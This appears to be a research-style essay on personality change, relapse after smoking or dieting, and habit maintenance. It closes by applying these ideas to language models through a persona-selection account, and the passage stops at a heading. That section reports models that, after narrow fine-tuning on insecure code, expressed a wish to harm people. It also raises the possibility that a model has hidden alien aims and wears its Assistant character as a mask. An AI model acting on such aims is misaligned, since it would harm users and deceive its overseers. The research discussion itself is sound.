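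Both accounts could be partly right. The TESSERA framework describes one route to trait change through habit, reward and imitation, and another through reflection, in which people think and talk about what they have done. Jarrett reports that Hudson and Fraley found signs in their data of a loop in which students' goals led to new behaviour, the behaviour changed how they saw themselves, and the new self-image led to more of the behaviour.

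*Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) examined this process week by week, using data from 679 people in the trial of the PEACH coaching app who wanted more emotional stability, conscientiousness or extraversion. At the end of each of 11 weeks, participants rated their states during that week, on items such as "I was rather quiet", and how far they had drawn on their strengths, gained insight into themselves and practised new behaviour.

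All the targeted states rose over the 11 weeks, by an average of 0.54 points on a five-point scale for emotional stability, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.30 for extraversion.

The researchers then compared each person with her own average, so that differences between keen and reluctant people would not distort the result. When a participant reported more strengths, insight and practice than usual, her states tended to be higher than usual the following week. The link was weak, although effects of its size count as moderate in this kind of analysis. A one-standard-deviation increase in strengths, insight and practice preceded a rise of 0.07 standard deviations in the state. The rise was 0.11 in the extraversion group and 0.08 in the emotional stability group, and the researchers detected no link in the conscientiousness group.

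They found no link in the other direction, as an unusually outgoing or calm week did not tend to come before a week with more practice and insight. This somewhat weakens the objection to the challenge study that people practised more because they were already changing. If that were so, the outgoing or calm weeks should sometimes have come first. But the analysis would miss any influence that worked within a single week, and people did tend to be more outgoing or calmer in the weeks when they practised more.

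The study provides much less evidence on whether acting matters more than thinking. Participants' ratings of strengths, insight and practice rose and fell together from week to week, with within-person correlations of about 0.90, so Allemand and colleagues combined them into one score. When they looked at the three separately, practice and strengths correlated more strongly with the same week's states (0.27 and 0.28) than insight did (0.15). That fits the view that people change by acting, but a participant who felt she had had a good week might have rated everything highly.

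More importantly, the study measured weekly states, not traits, so it tests only the first half of the theory. The evidence described earlier on the second half is mixed. In Küchler and colleagues' course, larger rises in states went with larger trait gains for emotional stability but not for extraversion. The character-strengths trial did not find this link either.

Allemand and colleagues also mention a one-year follow-up of the PEACH participants, in which the gains in extraversion and conscientiousness had held and people who wanted to become less neurotic had improved further. Those who answered after a year were more conscientious, agreeable and open, and less neurotic, than those who didn't, so the follow-up may overstate how well the app's effects last. The challenge study has no comparable evidence. Hudson and colleagues say that research on self-directed change had mostly followed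 people for about four months, and that people might later return to their original trait levels.

### When someone else chooses the trait

If only behaviour matters, acting differently should change people even when they never asked to change. Nathan Hudson tested this in two four-month experiments, described in *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation*, an article from his university, SMU. In the first, he randomly assigned 175 students to work on either conscientiousness or emotional stability and let them pick tasks for that trait, such as cleaning their desks. In the second, more than 400 students chose a trait, but half unknowingly received tasks aimed at a different one.

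Whether wanting to change mattered depended on the trait. Students who completed more conscientiousness tasks became more conscientious, even if they had not chosen the trait and didn't know what the tasks were for. Tasks for emotional stability helped only students who had chosen to work on it. For other students, the tasks had no effect or made them less emotionally stable.

Hudson suspects that the difference lies in the tasks. A student can tidy her room without caring about tidiness, but writing in a journal or thinking about positive things may calm her only if she wants to use it for that purpose. The conscientiousness result is also less exposed to demand effects than most results in this field, because some of the students weren't told which trait their tasks targeted. They might still have guessed, since the purpose of a task like cleaning a desk is fairly obvious.

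Küchler and colleagues report a similar result for extraversion, though without random assignment. The older adults on their course gained as much extraversion as the younger ones, even though they were less keen to change.

Random assignment in Hudson's experiments shows whether people need to choose the trait, but not how much difference the tasks make, because students still decided how many to complete. The conscientiousness gains went to those who completed more, but a student who was already becoming more organised would probably have finished more of them. To measure the effect of acting, a researcher would have to randomly assign some students many tasks and others few, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who ignored their instructions. Excluding the students who didn't comply would reintroduce self-selection.

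## Why do people relapse after a change that seemed to work?

Few studies of deliberate personality change have followed people for more than a year. Researchers know much more about people who tried to stop smoking, lose weight or keep a New Year's resolution. Relapse, a return to the old behaviour after a period of change, is the usual outcome when people give up an addiction. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* (Hendershot, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2011) puts the relapse rate in the first year after quitting alcohol or tobacco at 80 to 95%.

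### When people relapse

Most smokers who relapse do so early. In *Modelling continuous abstinence rates over time from clinical trials of pharmacological interventions*, Jackson, McGowan and colleagues (2019) report that about a quarter of smokers who quit without help last a week, fewer than one in ten last six months and fewer than one in twenty last a year. They pooled 43 trials of stop-smoking drugs and found that 16.2% of participants who took a placebo had stayed off cigarettes for 12 weeks and 8.3% for 52 weeks.

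A survival curve shows what share of people have not yet relapsed at each point in time. The hazard rate is the risk of relapsing in the next short period, counting only people who have lasted until then:

weekly hazard = people who relapse during the week / people still abstinent when the week begins

If the hazard were constant, the same proportion of the remaining quitters would relapse every week. Jackson and colleagues found that a constant-hazard curve fitted the placebo results badly, while a power curve, in which the hazard keeps falling, fitted almost perfectly. Their fitted values imply roughly this formula for the share still abstinent after t weeks:

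share = (10t)^−0.387

The table applies the formula to 1,000 quitters and compares them with 1,000 imaginary quitters who have a constant relapse hazard of about 14% a week. At that rate, both groups have the same number of abstainers at week 12.

| Weeks since quitting | Falling risk: still abstinent | Falling risk: hazard over the next week | Constant risk: still abstinent | Constant risk: hazard over the next week |
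|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 24% | 857 | 14% |
| 4 | 240 | 8% | 539 | 14% |
| 12 | 157 | 3% | 157 | 14% |
| 26 | 116 | 1.4% | 18 | 14% |
| 52 | 89 | 0.7% | 0 | 14% |

After one week, the constant-risk group has twice as many people still abstinent as the other group. After 12 weeks, the numbers are equal. By the end of the year, nobody in the constant-risk group is still abstinent, while 89 people in the other group are. A good result at follow-up is therefore a poor predictor of later abstinence unless we also know how the risk has been changing.

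The formula is only a rough guide. Jackson and colleagues had enough data for just three follow-up points, at about 12, 24 and 52 weeks, so the early values are guesses. The formula also overestimates relapse in later years. Extended for another decade, it predicts that about 60% of people who have quit for a year will relapse, whereas long follow-ups suggest that about 30% do.

The weekly relapse rate among people who haven't yet relapsed can fall even if quitting gets no easier for anyone. Suppose each person's weekly risk of relapse stays constant, at 50% for half of a group and 1% for the other half. About a quarter of the group relapses in the first week. After 12 weeks, nearly everyone in the high-risk half has relapsed, so the weekly rate among those remaining is about 1%.

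Lost weight returns more steadily. *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies of people who had stopped taking weight-loss drugs. On average, these people had lost 8.3 kg and then regained 0.4 kg a month, a rate that would return them to their starting weight after 1.7 years. People who had been through behavioural programmes, which support changes in diet and exercise, had lost 5.1 kg on average but regained 0.1 kg a month, with a projected return to their starting weight after 3.9 years. Regain was slower after the programmes even for the same initial loss, perhaps because people kept using skills they had learned there. The comparison is indirect, though, because the drugs and the programmes were tested in separate sets of trials.

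Researchers disagree about whether people regain weight at a steady rate. West and colleagues found no sign that the rate changed over time, while the review *Beyond efficacy* states that most of the regain happens in the first six months. Only one of the drug studies followed people for more than a year after treatment, so any date for a full return to the original weight is a projection. Averages can also hide large differences between people, and a small proportion did keep the weight off.

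People also abandon many New Year's resolutions early, though most resolutions don't involve withdrawal from a drug. *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) cites an older study of 200 people by Norcross and Vangarelli. In that study, 77% were still keeping their resolutions after a week, 55% after a month, 43% after three months and 40% after six months. Only 19% were successful at two years, so many people who had lasted six months later failed.

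Newer studies give higher figures, but these depend heavily on who answered. Oscarsson and colleagues followed 1,062 Swedes and counted people as successful if they rated their own success at 70% or more. In January, 89% of respondents were successful, and in December, 55% were. Almost a third of the participants did not answer in December. If all of them had failed, the December figure would be 38%.

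Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, surveyed 2,000 Americans with resolutions. Of the 577 who answered the last survey, in November, 78% were still pursuing their resolution, 10% had achieved it and 12% had quit. But each survey went only to people who had answered the one before, and the 506 who reported continuing or finishing were only a quarter of those who started. Those who stayed in the study had been slightly less motivated at the start than those who left, so we can't assume that everyone who left had given up.

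### Why the old behaviour can come back

Research on animal learning offers part of an explanation. Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at a signal that came before food. When he repeated the signal without food, the dogs stopped salivating, which psychologists call extinction. But some of the old learning must have survived, because the salivation could return if Pavlov waited and then gave the signal again, as *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* recounts.

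The psychologist Mark Bouton and others have developed this idea, largely through experiments with rats. A typical experiment has three steps:

1. In chamber A, a tone comes before a mild shock until the rat freezes whenever it hears the tone.
2. In chamber B, which looks and smells different, the tone comes without a shock until the rat stops freezing.
3. The experimenter returns the rat to chamber A and plays the tone alone.

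After a rat learns that a tone signals a shock, repeatedly playing the tone without the shock in chamber B stops the rat from freezing there, a process called extinction. When the rat hears the tone in a different chamber, it freezes again, an effect known as renewal. If extinction had erased the link between tone and shock, the change of chamber shouldn't matter. The usual explanation is that the rat now has two memories, one that the tone means shock and another that in chamber B it doesn't, and the surroundings help determine which one prevails. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes drug-seeking in the same way, saying that extinction adds a new memory that is tied to its setting and competes with the original.

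*Sound check, stage design and screen plot* describes another version of the experiment, in which the final test takes place in a third chamber that is new to the animal. If fear returns there too, the old learning has carried over to a new place better than the extinction has. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* suggests that the old behaviour comes back in some detail. Animals that relapsed did not respond at random but reproduced part of their earlier pattern of response locations.

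The old response can also return with time alone, as it did in Pavlov's dogs, which is called spontaneous recovery. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk, who extinguished rats' fear and then tested different groups after delays of up to 14 days. Rats tested after longer delays showed more fear.

In reinstatement, the response returns after the animal encounters the original shock, food or drug again. *Minding the Gap* applies this to smokers. A smoker who has seen an ashtray many times without smoking may stop craving a cigarette when she sees it. If she then takes in some nicotine, even with no ashtray in view, the ashtray may trigger her craving again.

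An old behaviour may also reappear when a newer one stops being rewarded. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) call this resurgence in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*.

A student who overcomes her fear of speaking up by joining a debating club may have learned only that speaking is safe there. If the learning account applies to her, the fear could return at a wedding, after a summer without debates, or after one humiliating conversation. She might also go quiet again if people stopped responding warmly. The trait-change trials described earlier did not test these predictions. Fine-tuning a language model raises a similar question about whether the old behaviour is gone or only suppressed.

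Extinction is an imperfect model of quitting, however. The dogs learned that food no longer followed the signal, but a cigarette would still deliver nicotine to a smoker who has quit. A brief return of the old behaviour in an experiment also differs from abandoning a change. *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”* points out that such returns are usually temporary, and that continuing an effective treatment can reverse them.

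Spontaneous recovery also fits poorly with the timing of relapse. If time alone strengthened the old response, the risk of returning to smoking should rise in the weeks after quitting, but it falls. One reason may be that people who quit keep seeing ashtrays and lighters without smoking, which further extinguishes the response, while Quirk's rats spent the delay in their home cages without hearing the tone. The learning account is better at explaining why relapse remains possible and where it is likely than at explaining when most relapses happen.

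### From one lapse to a relapse

The psychologist Alan Marlatt wanted to know why one cigarette so often ends an attempt to quit. He distinguished a lapse, a single return to the old behaviour, from a full relapse. In his model, as Hendershot and colleagues describe it, the process starts with a high-risk situation, such as a bad mood or a party where others are smoking. If the person has a way of coping, such as leaving the room, she becomes more confident and less likely to relapse. If she doesn't, her confidence falls, the cigarette seems more appealing and she may lapse. *Relapse Prevention* (Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt, 1999) also includes slower influences, such as a person's general way of life.

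How a person interprets a lapse affects what they do next. A woman who has quit smoking and then has a cigarette at a party may blame the party and go back to not smoking. Or she may take the cigarette as proof that she has no willpower, feel guilty and give up. Marlatt called this second reaction the abstinence violation effect. He expected it to be more common among people who see quitting as either a total success or a total failure.

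Lapses tend to become relapses. *Predictors of smoking relapse among self-quitters* (1992) followed 235 adults who had tried to stop on their own, and 95% of those who smoked at all went back to their regular pattern. This doesn't show that the first cigarette caused the relapse, because heavily addicted people may be more likely both to smoke that cigarette and to relapse.

An experiment can deal with this problem. In *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers* (2011), researchers randomly assigned 63 smokers who had gone 48 hours without a cigarette to smoke two or wait half an hour. They attributed part of the lapse's effect on relapse to the surge in craving that followed the cigarettes. This mechanism differs from Marlatt's because craving can surge whether or not a smoker blames herself.

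The most direct test of the abstinence violation effect among these studies gave it little support. *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation* used electronic diaries to record how 203 smokers reacted to each lapse as it happened. Their reactions to the first lapse did not predict whether they eventually relapsed. After later lapses, smokers who blamed themselves more or whose guilt had increased took slightly longer to lapse again, which is the opposite of what Marlatt's account predicts. The hazard ratio for guilt was 0.96, so each one-unit increase in guilt was associated with a 4% lower risk of another lapse at any given moment.

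The same study gave more support to other parts of the model. Smokers who felt more confident after a lapse went longer before the next one, and those whose mood worsened from lapse to lapse lapsed again sooner. Guilt may sometimes show that a person still cares about quitting, which would make it a better sign than indifference.

Evidence from drinkers is more favourable to Marlatt. Hendershot and colleagues describe research on social drinkers who set themselves limits. Those who were more distressed about exceeding a limit went on to drink more. They also cite a study in which smokers used a coping strategy in 91% of the temptations they resisted but only 24% of their lapses. But a very strong temptation could both prevent people from coping and make them smoke.

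Treatments based on the model have modest effects. A meta-analysis of 26 studies with 9,504 participants found a correlation of 0.14 between receiving such treatment and reduced substance use. Hendershot and colleagues add that there is little evidence that training in coping skills improves how people cope, so the treatments may not work in the way Marlatt intended.

### What forecasts relapse

How long a change has lasted helps predict whether it will continue. In the trials that Jackson and colleagues pooled, a participant on placebo started with about an 8% chance of lasting a year, which rose to about 51% for those who reached 12 weeks. *Immediate versus delayed quitting and rates of relapse among smokers* looked only at people who had been abstinent in weeks 9 to 12 of treatment. Those who had quit late were less likely to last until week 52 than those who had quit at once. Longer practice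 may have protected the early quitters, or they may have been less addicted to begin with.

Confidence predicts relapse less well than most theories of relapse imply. Hendershot and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 54 studies in which more confident smokers were less likely to smoke later. The effect was d = 0.21 when researchers measured confidence before the quit attempt and 0.47 when they measured it after quitting day. The later measurement probably predicts better partly because people who have already slipped feel less confident. Among people who had stopped, confidence accounted for only about 2% of the variation in outcomes.

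Craving and withdrawal symptoms predict relapse inconsistently. Withdrawal often fails to predict it, although studies that track withdrawal symptoms in detail over time have had more success. Bad moods help predict lapses mainly in the short term. In one diary study, smokers' moods were no worse in the days before a lapse but deteriorated in the hours leading up to it. A questionnaire on the last day of a program would miss that change, and a warning a few hours ahead is of little use for predicting who will still be abstinent in a year.

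If renewal experiments are a good guide to human relapse, exposure to old cues should make relapse more likely. Researchers have tried to measure how strongly such cues attract a person's attention, for example by timing how much drug-related words slow people on a simple task. *Does Attentional Bias Predict Relapse in Addiction?* reviews these studies and reports inconsistent results, some from samples as small as 14 and 35 people. The tests also don't measure how often someone will encounter the cues in daily life, and a change of surroundings can reduce that exposure.

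How much people enjoyed pursuing a resolution predicted their success better than how important they considered it. Woolley and colleagues asked people how enjoyable and how important their resolution was, and about four months later asked how well they had kept it. People who enjoyed pursuing it more reported more success at each follow-up. These links were weak, with standardised coefficients of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.08, and importance had no reliable link to success. Nearly everyone rated their resolution as important, so these ratings varied little, but the researchers found that this did not fully explain why enjoyment was the better predictor.

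### Are smoking and weight good guides to personality?

Nicotine withdrawal makes quitting harder, and the body also resists weight loss. *Resistant and Refractory Obesity* describes weight regain after stopping weight-loss drugs as a predictable bodily process, not a failure of willpower. In one trial, people who stopped taking the drug semaglutide regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year. A student who has become more outgoing faces no obvious physical resistance of this kind, so the 80 to 95% relapse rate for alcohol and tobacco shouldn't be applied to her, especially as participants in the trials described earlier reported keeping some trait changes for a year.

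Tiredness may be a better parallel. *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse* discusses the theory that the accumulated effort of not smoking wears down people's motivation and can lead to relapse even after withdrawal symptoms have passed. A student who has to force herself to talk at every party might tire in the same way.

The abstinence violation effect should also matter less for traits, because one quiet evening doesn't make someone shy in the way that one cigarette breaks a rule against smoking. It may matter more if the student adopts an absolute rule, such as never eating lunch alone. The Swedish resolution study by Oscarsson and colleagues offers a hint of this. Participants randomly assigned to receive extra help, including advice to set specific goals with deadlines, rated themselves as less successful than those who received simpler support, and no more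 successful than those who received none. The researchers suggest that precise goals make failures easier to see.

Smokers and dieters are also mostly trying to do less of something. In the Swedish study, 59% of people who had resolved to do or achieve something considered themselves successful after a year, compared with 47% of people who had resolved to avoid or stop something. In the group course that Küchler and colleagues tested, however, participants' own ratings showed that gains in emotional stability, where people often hope to worry less, outlasted gains in extraversion, where they often hope to talk more.

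## What keeps a changed behaviour in place once the effort stops?

Effort can sustain a change for weeks or months, but few people keep trying for years. If the shy student is still outgoing at thirty, something else is probably sustaining the change by then. The main candidates are habit, surroundings, motives, identity and other people's expectations.

### Why starting and keeping are different problems

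Kwasnicka, Dombrowski and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical explanations for maintenance of behaviour change*, reviewed 100 theories that include hypotheses about how changes last. In their account, old and new behaviours compete at every moment, and a person does whichever is stronger in that situation. People tend to begin a change when their motivation is unusually high and little else needs their attention, but both conditions then return to normal. A student may resolve to be outgoing in the first week of term, when everyone wants friends and no essays are due, but she has to keep it up in November, when she is less motivated and has essays to write.

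A person's reasons for the behaviour may also have to change. People often start because they expect a distant and uncertain benefit, such as better health. According to many theories, they continue if they enjoy the behaviour, are satisfied with its results or feel that it suits them, which they can't know until they have tried it. Deciding when to act, as in an if-then plan, should likewise matter most at the start, while planning for obstacles should matter more later.

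Habit theories imply that a new behaviour needs less self-control as people repeat it. But other theories treat self-control as a limited supply that runs down with use, so a long period of restraint makes a lapse more likely.

These are mostly hypotheses, and Kwasnicka and colleagues say that many of the theories lack systematic tests. Some well-known theories don't distinguish starting a behaviour from keeping it up. *Physical Activity Maintenance*, a review of research on exercise, lists the theory of planned behaviour among these, because it uses intention to explain both a first attempt and sustained behaviour.

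### Habit

A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action. At first the student has to decide to speak to the person next to her in a lecture. If she does it every time she sits down, sitting down should eventually prompt her to speak without much need to decide. She would then depend less on remembering her goal or feeling motivated.

*How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2009) tracked this process in 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students. Each chose something healthy to do once a day after a regular cue, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner. For 84 days they were meant to log on to a website, report whether they had done it, and rate statements such as "I do without thinking". Seven of these ratings gave an automaticity score from 0 to 42.

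The researchers fitted a curve to each person's scores:

automaticity = a − b·e^(−c × day)

Here a is the plateau that the score approaches, b is the distance between the starting score and the plateau, and c sets the speed. Among the people whom the curve fitted well, the median values were 35, 30 and 0.042. Putting these together gives an imaginary typical participant:

| Day | Automaticity score |
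|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 18.3 |
| 30 | 26.5 |
| 66 | 33.1 |
| 84 | 34.1 |

The score rises by more than seven points in the first week and by less than one point in the ninth. The curve never reaches its plateau, so Lally and colleagues calculated how long each person took to get 95% of the way there. The median was 66 days, and individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254.

The 66-day figure applies only to the 39 people, out of 82 with enough data, whose results fit the model well. They had done their chosen behaviour on a median of 88% of the days they reported, compared with 63% for eight others whose automaticity did not rise. A quarter of the 39 had estimates of 102 days or more, which are extrapolations because the study lasted 84 days.

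Missing one day did little harm. On 140 occasions, someone missed a day after three successful ones, and their automaticity score fell by an average of 0.29 points. Once people had resumed, their scores were 0.55 points higher than before the missed day, compared with a rise of 0.79 over a similar period without a miss. Lally and colleagues considered the two rises comparable. Longer gaps may do more harm, because an earlier study of exercise found that people who missed a whole week were less likely to keep going.

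*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies with 2,601 participants. Only four measured how long habits took to form, and one of those was the study by Lally and colleagues. Another found a median of 59 days for healthy eating, but only 23% of its participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. In a third, daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become habitual when done in the morning and 154 when done in the evening.

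Across 12 of the 20 studies that Singh and colleagues reviewed, habit scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations during the programmes. That figure compares people's scores before and after, so it includes any rise that would have happened anyway. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier review of exercise programmes that used control groups and found a smaller advantage of 0.31. They rated 11 of their 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

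These findings are stronger evidence that repetition makes an action feel automatic than that the action will last. Lally and colleagues took no measurements after the 12 weeks, so nobody knows how many participants were still eating fruit at lunch a year later. The daily questionnaire may also have worked as a reminder. Singh and colleagues cite research in which habit strength independently predicted behaviour, but people who already do something often tend both to report a strong habit and to keep doing it. The full version of the questionnaire even asks about past repetition.

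Habits are also narrower than traits, because each one depends on its own cue. To become outgoing through habit alone, the student would need many habits, each with a different cue. Complex actions may also never become fully automatic, and conversation is far more complex than drinking a glass of water. Gardner (2024) stresses in *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?* that habit is only one influence on what people do at any moment and that intention sometimes outweighs it.

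### Surroundings

If cues in the surroundings trigger a habit, moving somewhere else should weaken it. The best-known evidence comes from American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how the US government, worried that many soldiers would come home addicted, commissioned Lee Robins to find out what happened to them. She and her colleagues took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971, along with 450 who had tested positive for opiates. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months later and obtained urine samples from 92%.

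In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used enough to get withdrawal symptoms. After returning, 10% tried heroin but just under 1% became addicted. Even if all of them had been addicted in Vietnam, only about one in twenty of the soldiers addicted there would have relapsed in the first year. Over three years, 5% of the veterans were addicted at some point and 2% were addicted at the end. In other American studies from the period, more than 90% of treated heroin addicts went back to the drug within a year.

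One explanation is that the soldiers had left behind the places and people that prompted them to use heroin. Hall and Weier put more weight on price, purity, availability and social disapproval. In Vietnam, a day's supply of nearly pure heroin cost about $6, and most users smoked it. In the United States, a $20 bag was about 10% pure, which made injecting the most efficient way to use it. Most veterans said they could easily get heroin at home, but they feared addiction, ill health, arrest and the reaction of family and friends.

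The veterans' use of other drugs counts against an explanation based only on cues. They had also used cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates in Vietnam, and they kept using them at similar rates at home. Heavy drinking increased after their return, especially among former heroin users. If leaving Vietnam had been enough to break their drug habits, their use of these other drugs should have declined too.

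The comparison with treated addicts is also unfair, because some of the contrast comes from comparing mild addictions with severe ones. Most of the soldiers had used heroin less than daily and for under a year, and only 9% of users mainly injected it. The few who became addicted again at home and sought treatment relapsed as often as other American patients. Long-term users can also stop without a shared return home, though it may take them much longer. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health Among People with Heroin Dependence* reports that past-month use in an Australian group fell from 98.7% to 24.4% over 18 to 20 years.

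Hurricane Katrina provided a better test of the effect of moving. Ex-prisoners who choose to move away may differ from those who go home, perhaps because they are more determined to avoid trouble. But in 2005 the hurricane destroyed many homes in New Orleans, and some people leaving prison had to settle elsewhere whether or not they wanted to. *Residential change as a turning point in the life course of crime* uses this to separate the effect of moving from differences between people who choose to move and those who don't. Those who moved to a new parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county, were substantially less likely to return to prison over three years than those who went back. Their risk was never higher during that period, so moving did not merely delay their return to prison.

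The study doesn't show which part of moving helped, because a new parish means different employers, police and parole officers as well as different friends. It also measured return to prison rather than crime itself.

Studies of ordinary home moves suggest that much of the benefit may be brief. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) analysed survey data from 18,053 people in the UK. People with strong environmental views drove to work less than others, but only if they had moved recently, and the difference shrank over time after the move. Perhaps a move makes people reconsider how they travel until a new routine takes over.

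In a field experiment by the psychologist Bas Verplanken (described in PsyPost, 2017), recent movers also responded more than other people to a programme promoting greener behaviour, but he measured them after only eight weeks. Whitmarsh (2025), in *Moments of Change and Low-Carbon Behaviors*, reviewed research on a wider range of life changes and found mixed results.

Moving can disrupt a new habit as easily as an old one. A student who learns to talk to strangers in one lecture hall loses the cue of that room when she graduates. A move should therefore help most if it comes when someone starts changing a behaviour and the new surroundings then stay the same. This fits the laboratory finding that old responses can return in a new setting.

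### Reasons of one's own

Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, predicts that people who change their behaviour because they want to will keep the change for longer than people who do so because of pressure or reward, since the latter lose their reason to act when the pressure or reward stops.

The opposite result is plausible, because a reward might keep someone exercising long enough to form a habit or discover that she likes it. Kwasnicka and colleagues note that people can come to value things they first did for external reasons. To find out, researchers would have to pay a randomly chosen group, stop paying, and some months later compare its members with people they never paid.

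The evidence discussed so far is less direct. *Facilitators and barriers for lifestyle change in people with prediabetes* states that outside pressure and rewards are often not enough to maintain a change, but it cites earlier work for this and does not test it. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which people formed stronger habits when they had chosen them themselves, but how well a habit forms may not predict what people do years later. In the survey of New Year's resolutions by Woolley and colleagues, people who enjoyed pursuing their resolution kept it somewhat better over the following months. This is closer to a test of persistence, although people may enjoy a resolution more because they already find it easy.

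In Nathan Hudson's experiments, students could become more conscientious without having chosen to work on it, though they could not become more emotionally stable that way. The gains in conscientiousness count against a strong version of the theory. But the experiments lasted only four months, so the unchosen gains could still have faded faster than chosen ones afterwards.

### Identity and other people

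A person can also keep a change because it has become part of how she sees herself, or because other people now expect it of her. At first, her self-image and other people's expectations are likely to work against the change. Jackson and Wright discuss forces that keep personality stable and so prevent lasting change. They also describe four mechanisms that could produce change, which they call preconditions, triggers, reinforcers and integrators. These mechanisms appear in many theories, but they judge the evidence for them "mixed and inconclusive".

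The Noba textbook chapter *Personality Stability* (2019) lists four processes that keep personality stable, and the shy student could encounter all of them. Quiet hobbies appeal to her (attraction), and a club looking for a host picks someone livelier (selection). She persuades her friends to stay in (manipulation), and she leaves a noisy job after a month (attrition). Her manner also affects how others treat her. If she says little, people stop asking her questions, which gives her fewer chances to talk.

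The same processes could protect the change once she has made it. If she becomes known as the person who organises outings, friends will ask her to organise the next one. A job in sales would require her to talk every day, whether or not she felt like it. On this view, a new role supports a trait better than a resolution does, because other people remind her and notice when she stops.

Evidence on whether roles do this is mostly correlational. *A Quasi-Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Compulsory and Voluntary Treatment Settings* examined relapse among people who had been through drug treatment in Hunan, China. The odds of relapse (the chance of relapsing divided by the chance of not relapsing) were 2.7 times as high for people without jobs as for people with them, and 6.5 times as high for people on bad terms with their families as for people on good terms. The odds for people who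 lived with their families were about a third of the odds for those who lived alone or with others. But relapse can also make someone lose a job or damage family relationships, so these figures don't show which came first.

Identity raises the same difficulty. A woman who exercises regularly may start to think of herself as sporty, which may keep her exercising or may make no difference to whether she continues. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between habit and identity in health behaviors*, pooled studies of how habit and identity are related, and note that earlier studies had found correlations of varying strength. Such a correlation can't show whether identity helps a behaviour last beyond the effect of habit. To find out, researchers would have to measure identity early, among people who were behaving alike, and see who was still doing so a year later.

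### Which predictors have the best evidence?

The ranking below gives most weight to studies in which the predictor came before the outcome and something other than the person's own choice helped determine the predictor. It does not rank predictors by effect size, because the studies measured effects too differently to compare.

| Rank | Predictor | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
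| 1 | Lasting change of surroundings | Ex-prisoners displaced by a hurricane were less likely to return to prison for three years | Moving changes many things at once |
| 2 | Habit | Repeating an action after the same cue makes it feel more automatic | Lally and colleagues did not check whether the action lasted |
| 3 | Enjoyment and personal reasons | People who enjoyed a resolution more kept it slightly better months later | Enjoyment may reflect early success |
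| 4 | Roles and other people's expectations | Former drug users with jobs and good family relationships relapsed less | Relapse can damage both |
| 5 | Identity | People's identities and habits tend to go together | Either could produce the other |

Habit and enjoyment could reasonably be ranked in the opposite order. The evidence that repetition builds habits is stronger than any evidence on enjoyment, but the resolution survey on enjoyment at least measured whether people were still keeping their resolutions months later. Roles might also rank higher if a study could assign them at random, much as the hurricane partly randomized where people lived.

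## How far can evidence about people be carried over to language models?

People seem more likely to keep up a new behaviour when their surroundings support it and when it becomes a habit. A language model has no home or friends, so these findings may not apply to it at all. The main reason to think some of them might is that models learn from human writing and seem to organise their behaviour around the kinds of characters in it.

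### Models as simulators of characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate a huge range of characters, or personas, during pretraining, because to predict the next line of a story or a forum quarrel it has to work out what a particular person would say. In their account, fine-tuning then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

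The formal version in *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona would give the trained answer

Suppose a model starts with 80% of its weight on a flattering Assistant and 20% on a candid one. The candid Assistant would give a particular frank reply to a weak business plan half the time, and the flattering one would give it one time in twenty. After one example of that reply, the candid Assistant's weight is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the flattering one's is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the candid share rises to 71%. A second example raises it to 96%.

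Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating. Still, the calculation shows why training a chatbot on frank replies about business plans might also make it franker about poems.

Some experimental results fit this account. Models trained to insert security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said the United States had 38 states. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that controls much of the harmful behaviour caused by such narrow training. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters, so the training seems to have drawn on a character the model had already learned.

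A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory could equally have explained the opposite result, a model that stayed harmless after training on insecure code, because most such code comes from careless programmers rather than malicious ones. The reply was that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that the bird names are hard to explain the other way. The commenter mostly accepted the point about the birds but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance, which seems fair.

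Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant character explains. The underlying model might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. It might instead have alien aims and use the character as a mask, or it might contain a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged. In the last two cases, a change to the Assistant's character might not determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks and colleagues think the persona account could become less useful as developers do more training after pretraining, though they saw no sign of this during 2025.

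### Character as a shared cause

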